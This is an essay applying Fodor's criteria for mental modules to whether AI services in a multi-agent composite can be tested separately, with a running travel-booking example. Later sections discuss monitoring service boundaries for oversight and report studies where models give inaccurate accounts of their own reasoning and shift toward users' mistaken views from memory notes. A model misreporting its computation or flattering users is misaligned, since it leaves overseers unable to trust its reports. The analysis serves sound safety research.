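# Fodor's criteria for mental modules as a test of whether AI services are separable

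## Fodor's nine marks of a module and what it means for an AI service to be separable

A mental module, in philosophy and cognitive science, is a part of the mind that does one kind of job largely on its own. Standard candidates include the parts that recognise faces and work out the grammar of a heard sentence. The modern form of the idea comes from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), who described nine marks of a module in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The book found a large following. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, its followers included evolutionary psychologists who went on to claim that even high-level thought is modular, which Fodor never accepted.

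Many AI products now consist of several AI systems that call one another. One can describe such a product as a set of separate systems that people can test and vouch for individually, or as one system with several parts. The choice matters in practice because a test of one system alone means little if it works differently when connected to the others. Fodor's marks are useful here because several of them, including the most important one, concern what information enters and leaves a part, which one can examine in a machine as well as in a brain.

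### Fodor's picture of the mind

Fodor divides the work of the mind into stages. First, transducers such as the retina and the cochlea convert light or sound into a form the brain can compute with, without adding or losing information. Input systems, which handle perception and language parsing, then use this raw data to infer what is in the world. Their output goes to the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans using everything the person knows.

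When someone at an airport hears the words "the flight is delayed", the cochlea turns pressure waves into nerve signals, and an input system infers which words were spoken and how they fit together. The central systems then decide whether to believe the speaker and whether there is now time for lunch. Fodor argues that the input systems are modules but the central systems are not, because almost anything a person believes may turn out to be relevant to anything else.

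The nine marks, in Fodor's order and with glosses that mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), are these:

1. Domain specificity: the system handles only a restricted range of inputs and questions.
2. Mandatory operation: the right input switches the system on and it runs to completion, whatever the person wants, so that an English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
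3. Limited central access: the rest of the mind sees the system's output but not its intermediate steps.
4. Speed: the system finishes in about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while processing an input, the system can use only that input and its own store, and nothing held elsewhere.
6. Shallow output: what comes out is cheap to compute and limited in what it can say, on the level of "dog" or "chair" and not of "proton".
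7. Fixed neural architecture: the system runs on its own circuitry in a fairly definite part of the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage can disable the system and leave the others more or less intact, as when a patient loses the ability to recognise faces and little else.
9. Characteristic development: the system matures on a schedule that comes mainly from within, as when children everywhere go from single words at about 12 months to complex grammar at about 24.

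Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of the nine marks to an appreciable degree. He says that he is not defining his terms, and that by "modular" he always means modular "to some interesting extent". The marks do not carry equal weight, and he calls informational encapsulation perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) treats it as the essence of his view.

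The usual illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal even after a person has measured them and knows they match. That knowledge is in central memory, but the visual system cannot access it.

Encapsulation is easy to confuse with domain specificity. According to Samuels (2026) in *Modularity*, domain specificity restricts which inputs a system can process, while encapsulation restricts what information it can use once it has started processing. A face recogniser that accepted only faces but consulted all of its owner's beliefs about the person in front of her would be domain specific but not encapsulated.

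Encapsulation also helps explain some of the other marks, which is partly why it ranks first. A system that searches little information can be fast, and its output will tend to take little computation to produce. A system with no access to the person's wishes cannot stop when the person would like it to, so its operation is mandatory.

Researchers disagree about this ranking despite Fodor's influence, and *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (Butterfill, 2007) collects their views. Scholl and Leslie hold that encapsulation is the essence of a module, while Coltheart thinks domain specificity is. Sperber and Wilson deny that modules are encapsulated, and Carruthers denies that they are all domain specific. For AI services, the ranking does not need to rest on Fodor's authority, because encapsulation does more than the other marks to make testing a service in isolation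 useful.

### AI services and a travel booking

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest statement of the idea that advanced AI might come as a collection of services. It defines services as tasks performed for a client, which may be a person or another program, and adds that they typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". An AI service is then an AI system that performs a task within such bounds. Drexler's example is translation, in which the system takes in text, returns text, and is finished. The system may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but the task doesn't require it to make plans about the world.

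Drexler argues that general intelligence does not have to sit inside one general agent. He observes that high-level services in both human organisations and software rely on lower-level ones, and that specialists have steady advantages in learning their own fields. A collection of services could handle an unforeseen task by developing a new service for it. He treats that development as itself a service, which narrower services for design, implementation, testing and so on can provide together. General ability then belongs to the whole pool, without any single service needing to have it.

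Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*, calling it "patchwork AGI". In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent sends a second to find news and company filings and a third to extract the revenue figures from them. A fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first writes the summary.

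A composite is a set of AI services that work together on one task. Its orchestrator is the service that splits up the task, calls the others and combines their results. For example, a user of a travel-booking composite asks for a flight to Lisbon and four nights near the conference centre, for at most 900 euros, and says she would like to be able to cancel. The orchestrator sends the dates, city and price limit to a search service, which returns some flights and three hotels. One hotel publishes its cancellation terms only in Portuguese, so the orchestrator sends that paragraph to a translation service. Once the user has chosen, a payment service receives the amount, currency and card reference, and charges the card.

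Drexler's definition does not settle whether these are four systems or one, because it identifies a service by what it does and leaves open which mechanism does it. He considers that an advantage, and compares it with the way software engineers separate a function from its implementation. Fodor's modules, by contrast, are mechanisms. Samuels finds the same ambiguity in the old notion of a mental faculty, which sometimes meant a capacity and sometimes the structure underlying it. He notes that people can book flights online, but nobody supposes that they have a faculty for it. Search, translation and payment are different capacities, and Drexler expected services of different kinds to run on substantially distinct systems. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that cooperating agents may be copies of a single base model, the general model from which developers make several services by prompting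 or further training.

Fodor and programmers also use the word "encapsulation" differently. Drexler lists encapsulation and modularity among the software concepts that his model fits, but programmers usually call a component encapsulated when other code cannot access or depend on its inner workings. That is closer to Fodor's limited central access. A component that completely hides its inner workings but can read every file on the machine is encapsulated in the programmer's sense but not at all in Fodor's.

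### Behaviour alone and behaviour in place

On page 128 of his book, Fodor explains why it matters to psychologists whether a system is modular. A science makes progress when it can artificially isolate parts of its subject that behave much as they do in place. He thinks modules are such parts and central systems are not, so he expected little from the scientific study of thought.

Anyone who tests an AI service before release relies on the same condition. Drexler says a main attraction of his model is that stable products made for a specific purpose can be tested extensively before deployment. But the results are useful only if the service keeps behaving as it did in the test. A service is separable, as the term is used here, if it behaves inside a composite much as it does when tested alone. Fodor was writing about experiments on people, so applying his remark to software testing is an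 inference, though a small one.

The connection with encapsulation takes only a little notation. Let x be the request that a service receives, and let s be its own store: its trained weights, its standing instructions, any private database. Let w be everything held elsewhere in the composite, such as the conversation with the user and the orchestrator's plan. In general the output is some function f(x, s, w). A tester who has the service alone tries many values of x, keeps s as it will be on release, and leaves w empty. If the service is encapsulated, w makes no difference:

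f(x, s, w) = f(x, s, ∅) for every w.

The tester's results for a given request will then hold for that request in any composite. (The outputs of language models often vary from run to run, so for them the equation applies to the probabilities of the outputs.) If w does make a difference, the tester has tried only its empty value, and the service may never run with that value again.

Suppose the translation service in the travel composite can read the orchestrator's running notes on the user's wishes. In the test, the service translated the hotel's Portuguese clause as "no refunds". In the composite, where the notes record that the user would like to be able to cancel, it translates the same clause as "refunds at the hotel's discretion". The test result no longer holds for the service, even though neither the service nor the clause has changed.

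Encapsulation deals with w, but x and s can also cause problems. An orchestrator may send requests unlike anything in the test. Domain specificity helps here, because a tester has some hope of covering a narrow range of inputs. The store may also drift. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that an agent with a memory is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change.

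Separability concerns the individual services, and services that each work as tested can still fail together. If the search service quotes hotel prices without the city tax, as it always has, and the payment service charges whatever total it receives, the user can pay 931 euros against a limit of 900 even though both services behave exactly as they did in testing. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, where a property is compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone. The proof constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input alone but unsafe together.

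Empirical work on testing supports the same conclusion. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume, among other things, that evidence about components adds up to evidence about the assembly, an assumption that systems of agents weaken. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that an operator can get a whole group of agents to coordinate by improving the routing and protocols between them, without changing any agent, so evaluations of single agents would miss the coordination. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, add that if the agents belong to different organisations, some failures are beyond any one organisation's controls. A travel composite whose payment service belongs to a bank would normally be in this position.

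Separability still matters. When a composite of separable services goes wrong, an engineer can trust what the tests showed about each service and look for the fault in how the services fit together. Without separability, the engineer can't start from there, and it becomes hard to say in what sense the services are separate systems.

### What does not carry over from minds

Fodor was describing evolved minds, in which the marks tend to occur together. This clustering is what makes them marks, since a psychologist who finds several of them has some reason to expect the rest. Butterfill stresses that Fodor uses the list to point at a natural kind, a class of things with a common underlying nature, and that the list alone doesn't explain why the properties cluster.

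The expectation is much weaker for software, because an engineer can add or remove the marks nearly one by one. Faster chips will make a service quick without changing what it can read. A filter that passes only "yes" or "no" will make its output shallow, though the service may have consulted the whole composite before answering. Each mark therefore needs its own test, and having many of the marks that are easy to add is poor evidence for encapsulation.

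Drexler might well object to applying Fodor's marks to AI services at all. He considers it a mistake to think of intelligence as a property of mind-like systems, and stresses how far engineering differs from biological evolution. This is a strong objection to concluding from the marks that a service is a little mind. It is a weaker objection to asking what information a service can reach, since that is a question about data flow and would make sense even for a spreadsheet. There is also some evidence that the concept of modularity applies beyond brains. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modularity in language models, which arose under different pressures from brains, and suggests that this may reflect a general principle of intelligent organisation. However, that finding concerns the inside of a model and provides little evidence about how one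 service relates to another.

The marks also come in degrees, and Fodor sets no threshold for passing. Samuels describes the concept as vague and gradable, and suggests that having a mark to an interesting degree might mean having it to a greater extent than other faculties do. It is unclear what the other faculties would be for a payment service. The half-second limit on speed comes from the pace of human speech and vision, and has no special meaning for a machine. Separability also comes in degrees, since "much as it behaves when tested alone" can cover small or large deviations, and how large a deviation matters depends on the job. A slightly freer translation does no harm in a hotel's description of its breakfast room, but in the cancellation terms it could cost the user the price of the room.

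Innateness is the mark that fits AI services worst. In Fodor's sense, an innate module develops when the environment triggers something already specified, rather than through learning. A trained system gets nearly all its abilities from data. One could compare its architecture to the genes or, for a service made from a base model, compare the base model to the genes and the later prompting to upbringing. Fodor's account gives no reason to prefer either reading. The choice does not affect separability, because the equation above has no term for where s came from. If a translation service can use only the paragraph it is given and its own store, a test of it carries over to the composite whether its Portuguese was built in or learned.

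## Informational encapsulation: what a service can consult while it works

A service is encapsulated if f(x, s, w) = f(x, s, ∅), where x is the request, s is the service's own store and w is everything held elsewhere. Almost any service can meet this definition if the three are not carefully distinguished. Suppose the translation service in the travel composite looks up the user's wishes in the orchestrator's notes halfway through its work. If its developer counts the notes as part of x, the output depends only on the request and the service's own store, so the service meets the definition.

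The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count information that a system draws on while operating as input. Without this rule, every system would be encapsulated, and the term would be useless. A system's input is only what it receives to work on. If it fetches information from outside its own store while working, it is to that extent not encapsulated.

Fodor's example is the parser, the part of the mind that works out the structure of a heard sentence. He describes its work as an inference from sounds to what the speaker intended to utter. The premises can include the acoustics of the utterance and the grammar stored in the parser, "and nothing else". A patient may know that her dentist never makes jokes, but her parser can't use that knowledge. She can use it herself a moment later, when she wonders whether he meant what he said. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual system can't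 use the viewer's memory of having measured the lines, so that memory cannot change how they look.

An encapsulated system can still change over time. Segall and colleagues found in 1966 that Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich take this to show that long experience can alter how the visual system processes the lines, though they add that this may happen only in childhood. None of this suggests that learning a fact immediately changes how the lines look. The nearest parallel in an AI service is training, which doesn't violate encapsulation because it changes the service before release.

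Behavior can give evidence of encapsulation when one part of an animal fails to use information that the animal as a whole can use. Butterfill recounts an example from Ken Cheng, who reported in 1986 that a disoriented rat finds its location from geometric cues alone. When the geometry fits two places equally well, the rat does not use other features of its surroundings to choose between them, though it uses such features for many other purposes. Cheng proposed a module for location that takes in only geometric information. Other researchers have challenged his findings, but the example still illustrates this kind of evidence.

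### Two weaker properties

A system is cognitively impenetrable, a term from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, if the beliefs and desires held in central memory do not directly influence its processing. An encapsulated system is always impenetrable, since central memory is one of the sources it cannot consult. An impenetrable system might still consult a neighbouring perceptual system, in which case it is not encapsulated.

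The travel composite could easily contain such a case. Suppose the translation service can read the search service's list of hotel names, so that it leaves "Casa do Rio" untranslated, but cannot read the orchestrator's notes. It is then impenetrable without being encapsulated. A tester need not worry that the user's hopes about cancellation will directly affect the translation, but does have to consider that the list may have changed since the test.

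The philosopher Peter Carruthers weakened encapsulation in a different way, because he wanted to count the systems that reason and plan as modules, and they could hardly qualify under Fodor's version. Fodor meant narrow-scope encapsulation, in which a system can consult no outside information. Under Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation, a system can consult some outside information but not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the wide-scope term somewhat misleading, since a system encapsulated only in this sense is unencapsulated in Fodor's. Beaulac (2014), in *Back to the Fodor-modules*, complains that loose notions of a module tell us too little, like learning that a substance is a nonmetal when one could have learned that it is oxygen.

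The complaint seems even stronger for software, where nearly every service lacks permission to read some file somewhere. But it does help to know which files those are. Divide w into a part w₁ that the service can read and a part w₂ that it can't. Then

f(x, s, w₁, w₂) = f(x, s, w₁, ∅) for every w₂,

and a tester can ignore w₂ as long as she covers w₁. If w₁ is a glossary of two hundred hotel names, that is an afternoon's work. If w₁ is the whole conversation with the user, she will never get through it. Both services are wide-scope encapsulated, so the label by itself tells her almost nothing about how much testing lies ahead.

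### The dispute over human perception

Fodor thought that perception and language parsing were encapsulated. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that these systems rarely are, citing cases in which one sense affects another and cases in which knowledge seems to affect perception.

The best-known case of the first kind is the McGurk effect, reported in 1976. Viewers watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". If separate systems handle hearing speech and seeing lips, the first is using information from the second. But a single system may perceive speech using both sound and sight. In that case, the lip movements are part of its input, x, and the effect is consistent with encapsulation.

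That reply is less convincing for the double flash illusion. Shams and colleagues showed people a single flash together with two beeps, and they reported seeing two flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no plausible single specialised system here that would take in both flashes and beeps. The psychologists Firestone and Scholl argue in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) that such effects fit a process that stays within perception, because they take less than a tenth of a second and happen whether the viewer likes it or not. Both assessments can be right. The double flash is evidence against the encapsulation of vision from hearing, but it gives no sign that vision draws on beliefs, so it doesn't count against impenetrability.

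Phoneme restoration is a more direct challenge, because it seems to involve what the listener knows. In 1970 Richard Warren replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough in a recorded sentence, and listeners still heard the missing sound. The parser could restore it using its own list of English words. In a further experiment, though, listeners heard "*eel" as "wheel" when the sentence went on to mention an axle and as "peel" when it mentioned an orange. Both words are on the list, so the list alone can't explain which one listeners heard. A defender of Fodor can point out that "axle" is itself part of the incoming sound, but connecting it with "wheel" requires knowing that the two are related, and the two sides disagree about whether the parser itself stores such knowledge.

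In other experiments, the effect may be on what people conclude rather than what they see. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein reported in 2004 that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. The effort may have made the target look farther away, or the throwers may have concluded that it was farther away because they had struggled to reach it. To distinguish these explanations, Woods and colleagues in 2009 asked some people how far away the target visually appeared, and others how far away they felt it was once they took nonvisual factors into account. Only the second group showed the effect.

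Firestone and Scholl think the whole literature has problems of this sort. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of thought, desire or emotion on what people see, and argue that none gives compelling evidence. They list six pitfalls, including mistaking judgement for perception and participants guessing the purpose of an experiment. For example, people wearing heavy backpacks had judged hills to be steeper, but the effect vanished when Durgin and colleagues gave participants a cover story that the backpack held monitoring equipment.

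An earlier study had found that people who think about their unethical deeds rate a room as darker. In their cleverest test, Firestone and Scholl repeated it but replaced the numerical rating scale with a row of grey patches. If guilt darkened everything in view, the patches would look darker too, and the effect would cancel out. The effect persisted, so it was not an effect on how things looked. Their case is strong, but it covers only vision, so the wheel and the peel remain a difficulty for Fodor.

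The distinction between perception and judgement matters less for an AI service, because the client receives the final output. A mistranslated refund clause does the same harm whether the service misread the Portuguese or read it correctly and then softened the translation to please the user. The distinction would help mainly with repairs, since an engineer who knew that the softening happens in a final editing step could isolate that step and leave the rest alone.

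Firestone and Scholl also distinguish changing the input to perception from changing how perception processes it. People can change what they see by closing their eyes, but nobody regards this as thought penetrating vision, because only the input changes. Much of the evidence about language models needs sorting in the same way.

### Where a service gets its information

A service can consult its own store, which includes its weights, and the request x, which is whatever the caller sends. If the orchestrator pastes its notes into x, even a perfectly encapsulated service can have access to information about what the user is hoping for. A free-text request can include a lot of such information.

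A service may also fetch information at run time. It may use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the text the model reads. It may call tools, which are other programs such as a calculator or a web search, or read a memory that several services write to. Under the rule about inputs, none of this information belongs to x, but only some of it breaks encapsulation. A private dictionary that nobody else can alter is part of s. A calculator doesn't break encapsulation, because its answer depends only on the sum the service sends it. Shared memory clearly does, because its contents depend on what the other services have been doing.

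Encapsulation is harder to apply to language models because the request, retrieved passages and memories all reach the model as input in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Encapsulation is therefore a property of the service as its developer assembles it, including the software that chooses which text to give the model. The passages this software retrieves are fetches if it belongs to the service, but part of the request if it belongs to the caller.

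A tester can draw a service's boundary around whatever she tests as a unit, since no deep fact determines where it lies, but she has to keep it there. A developer who tests the model without its memory and then sells it with the memory attached has moved the boundary between the test and the sale.

### The fixed-request test

Given a boundary, one can test for encapsulation by holding the request fixed and changing what lies outside. Let C be the caller's store, which in the travel composite means the orchestrator's notes, plans and record of the conversation. C is part of w. If the service is encapsulated from its caller, then

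P(y | x, s, C) = P(y | x, s, C′)

for every output y, every request x and every pair of stores C and C′. Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, one changed answer proves nothing. The tester has to find out how often answers differ when nothing has changed, and then whether they differ more often when the store has.

In an example with invented numbers, a tester collects 1,000 cancellation clauses and records only whether each translation promises a refund, denies one or leaves it to the hotel. She runs every clause twice with a store of notes, C, that contains nothing about cancelling, and twice with a store, C′, that includes a note that the user would like to be able to cancel. Two runs with the same store give different results for 4% of the clauses, whichever store it is, and this is noise. A run with C and a run with C′ give different results for 19%. The other 15 percentage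 points are the effect of the notes, since chance could account for only a few points with 1,000 clauses, and they show that the service is not encapsulated from its caller.

The arithmetic behind the comparison is simple. For one request, let pᵢ be the probability of output i with store C, and qᵢ its probability with C′. Two runs with C differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², two runs with C′ with probability 1 − Σqᵢ², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Subtract the average of the first two from the third, and what remains is

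½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The excess is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. The tester needs repeat runs with both stores because, if C′ merely made the service more erratic, a baseline from C alone would give the wrong figure for the excess.

An excess of 15 points may also come from large changes on a minority of clauses, which would be worse than a slight drift across all of them. Suppose the 4% noise is spread evenly, so that each clause has one usual answer that the service gives about 98% of the time. Answers will then differ between the stores in about 4% of comparisons if a clause's usual answer stays the same, and in about 96% if it changes. To get 19% overall, the usual answer must have changed on about 16% of the clauses. On those 160 or so clauses, the service reliably gives one reading to a user who wants to cancel and another to a user who hasn't mentioned cancelling.

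A failed test is good evidence against encapsulation, but a passed test is weaker evidence for it, because nobody can try every store. A sensible tester picks stores that give the service a reason to change its answer. Cheng's experiment was informative because the features the lost rats ignored would have helped them. The tester should also check what the service has permission to read, because encapsulation is about what a system cannot consult, and a service that ignored the notes in a thousand trials may still read them on the next one.

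As a precaution borrowed from the grey patches, she can also cut the connection to the notes and run the comparison again. The excess should disappear. If it doesn't, the difference between C and C′ is affecting the results in some other way, perhaps through requests that she wrongly believed were identical.

### What a service cannot pass on

Drexler uses a related idea when he considers how people could control AI systems whose inner workings they do not understand. Information that is absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some information it was not given, but Drexler notes that one cannot infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that includes no language. He adds that a component "cannot transfer information that it does not have", however the components encode their messages, so the limit would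 hold even if two services came to communicate in a form that no human can read.

Drexler states this in words, but it corresponds to a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let F be a fact about the user, say whether she is going to Lisbon for a job interview. Let X be the request to the translation service and Y its output. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures, in bits, how much one's uncertainty about F shrinks on learning Y. Suppose F can affect Y only by way of X, so that the three form a chain F → X → Y. Then

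I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; X).

Translating a text, however intelligently, adds no information about the purpose of the trip. If an interview and a holiday are equally likely, the uncertainty about the purpose is one bit. The hotel's standard cancellation paragraph may contain none of that information, in which case its translation contains none either. If the payment service's only information about the trip comes from that translation, it has no information about whether the trip is for an interview.

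The inequality limits a service to the information in X, but X can contain more than people notice. If the paragraph names a hotel that mostly houses job candidates for the law firm next door, X carries information about F, and a capable service could work it out.

The premise fails when services share memory. If the orchestrator writes "job interview on Tuesday" into a memory M that the translation service reads, F can depend on Y through M as well as through X. The bound becomes I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; X, M), and the right-hand side may be the whole bit. Drexler's claim is still true, because he counts everything that crosses a component's boundary as input. But it no longer protects the user, since the component now has the information.

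A service that remembers earlier requests causes the same problem more slowly, because it may have stored F during one of them. Drexler notes that digital systems keep memory physically distinct, so developers can separate doing a task from learning over time. A service that begins each task with the same store keeps the chain intact.

The chain F → X → Y is the same condition as encapsulation, since it holds when only the request and the service's own fixed store affect the output. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to believe that a service is encapsulated. It adds a consequence for privacy but doesn't show that the output is accurate, because a service that has no information about the interview can still get the Portuguese wrong.

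### How far context moves a model's answers

Researchers have often measured how irrelevant material affects language models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added text that did not help to answer the question to items from eleven existing datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the questions alone, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with a random chat history, and 48.0 with a distractor written to resemble the question. Giving models tools such as retrievers and calculators improved their results on the original questions but worsened them when the irrelevant text was present.

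Models vary a good deal in how sensitive they are to irrelevant information. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several open-weight models solved every four-step logic problem even with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. Training a model to reason at length does not reliably protect it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models that read images generally mentioned irrelevant visual cues more often than the base versions did, and often treated those cues as evidence.

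None of these experiments shows a failure of encapsulation, at least for the model itself. The researchers added the distracting text or image to the input, so x changed, much as a person's visual input changes when she closes her eyes. Some of the models handled the new input badly, but that is a lack of robustness, which even a perfectly encapsulated service could have. The experiments do show how much could go wrong if a service's boundary let such material in.

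*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also measures the effect of material in the context window, though its notation nearly matches the fixed-request test. The study asked models a question x, gave them something to do, and asked x again. It defines a belief shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where c is the context that has built up in between. Because c sits in the context window together with x, it would count as outside information in a composite only if the service fetched it from elsewhere. After ten rounds of debate with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Reading texts on political topics moved xAI's Grok 4 on 27.2% of political questions. GPT-5 shifted on only 1.7% after doing its own research, which could be little more than the variation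 between runs.

Studies of memory come closer to a real test, because the question stays fixed while software adds stored material. Most of them examine sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then had several models answer requests for personal advice with and without those people's histories. A short memory profile of the user raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. A service built on GPT 5.1 might therefore pass a fixed-request test for sycophancy. This would again be useful robustness but not encapsulation, because the service could still consult the profile.

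*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative measurements. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morals, then asked a model a related question. The model saw the question alone, after the whole conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's mistaken view.

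On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 1.0% with the question alone. This can only be variation between runs, so it is the baseline, like the 4% in the invented example. The rate was 5.7% after the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from a memory system called Mem0, although those notes averaged only 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. On the science and medicine questions, no memory system pushed the rate above 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's mistake and drop the context that corrected it.

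Whether this is a failure of encapsulation depends on where the service's boundary is drawn. If the service is the bare model, the notes are part of its input, and only x has changed. If the service includes the memory system and nothing else writes to it, s has changed, and the service has drifted since its last test. If the orchestrator or other services write to the memory, w has changed. In that case the request is the same but the caller's store is different, and the answers differ far more often than noise would explain, which is a failure of encapsulation in Fodor's sense.

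Developers have a reason to accept that failure, because the same access can improve answers. In the moral cases where the user in the conversation had been right and the model had first answered wrongly, the memory systems led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time. An encapsulated service would have kept its wrong answers because it could not have consulted the conversation.

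## Limited central access: what the composite can see of a service's inner steps

Encapsulation limits what information flows into a system, and limited central access limits what flows out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as counterparts and illustrates the second with speech comprehension. When a passenger hears that her flight is delayed, her mind probably builds many descriptions of the sound, from speech sounds to words to grammar, but only the meaning reaches her awareness. She can report what the announcer said but not how she divided an unbroken stream of sound into words.

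A system can have limited central access without being encapsulated, and the reverse is also possible. A translation service that reads the orchestrator's notes but returns only the finished translation is not encapsulated, even though the orchestrator has no access to its intermediate steps. If the service instead received only the paragraph to translate and returned every draft along with the translation, it would be encapsulated and its steps would be fully accessible.

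Fodor's criterion concerns what the central systems, and conscious awareness in particular, can access. Applying it to AI services requires substituting the caller, usually the orchestrator, for the central systems.

### What a caller might see

A caller sees the service's output and may also see its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anyone can read this text, but it may omit or misdescribe what the network did. In principle, the caller could also see the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes to produce each word. These are a complete record, but people need special tools to interpret them, and companies that sell services over the internet rarely share the activations.

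Let y be the output and r the written reasoning. Let C be the orchestrator's store before the call and D its store afterwards. If the orchestrator has access only to the output, then

P(D | C, x, y, r) = P(D | C, x, y) for every r.

Once the orchestrator has a service's output, the reasoning behind that output has no further effect on what the orchestrator does. A tester can check this by replaying the same output with different reasoning attached and seeing whether the orchestrator's next move changes. Often this test is unnecessary, because the list of fields the service returns shows whether the orchestrator receives the reasoning at all.

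The payment service in the travel composite passes easily because it returns only "charged" or "declined" and an amount. If the bank's software declined the card because the purchase looked like fraud, the orchestrator doesn't receive that reason. Ordinary programming interfaces hide inner steps by design, so this is one of the marks that an engineer can add with almost no work.

Limited central access makes testing simpler. If the orchestrator receives only a service's output y, a tester needs to check only y. If the orchestrator also reads the reasoning r, the tester has to check that too, because a stray remark that the guest seems anxious to cancel could affect the orchestrator's plans.

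Limited central access is a drawback for oversight, though, because a caller cannot inspect the inner steps of a perfect Fodorian module. If the translation service softens the hotel's "no refunds" clause, the orchestrator can't find out why. It probably has no reason to suspect a problem, because the wrong translation reads as smoothly as the right one.

### Watching the boundaries

Drexler accepts that the inner workings of deep-learning systems may stay opaque, and thinks it would be unwise to plan on seeing inside them. He instead proposes functional transparency, which means understanding what each component does and what it exchanges with the others without understanding how it works. The builders of a composite can choose what information each component receives and monitor what passes between components.

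One method, which Drexler describes as a kind of "mind reading", is to watch which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. Calls to services for synthesising neurotoxins and delivering them in food might trigger a warning, even if nobody understands how the system represents its plan. A translation service that asked for the user's card details would also stand out.

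Another way to make more of a service's work visible is to train the service with external tools. Drexler argues that under the right training pressures, a system with access to an efficient tool will not develop the same ability itself. A service trained with a calculator would then send its sums to the calculator, and a monitor could see them. But a service made from a general base model may have learned arithmetic before it was given a calculator, so it may still do some sums internally, where the monitor can't see them.

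Drexler also suggests training a second network to extract a particular kind of information from a component's internal representations. If it succeeds, the representations contain that information. He limits this method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque". The method also requires access to the component's activations, which a developer has but an orchestrator usually doesn't.

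Watching a service's boundaries shows what it is working on better than how well it is doing the work. In the case of the softened refund clause, all that is visible is a paragraph going in and a translation coming out, with no suspicious call. An orchestrator could send the same paragraph to a second translation service and compare the results, but this doubles the translation work, and someone still has to decide which translation is right when the two disagree. Drexler lists checks by competing systems among the advantages of his model, but he presents his measures as options to explore and does not claim that any of them is sufficient.

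### Whether a model's account matches its computation

The orchestrator can also ask a service that communicates in natural language how it reached its answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a reason to be wary of the reply. Researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum while another computes its last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

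Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn on its own how to do arithmetic. The steps of the addition were unavailable for report even within a single model, which is close to Fodor's original criterion.

Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Anthropic found that such reasoning is sometimes accurate. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step that it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. The second finding is less secure because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation. Applying the method to a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours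 of human effort, so nobody could use it on every call in a travel composite.

Access to activations makes it possible to test whether an answer depends on an intermediate step, which the model's own account cannot establish. The researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which shows that it depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state.

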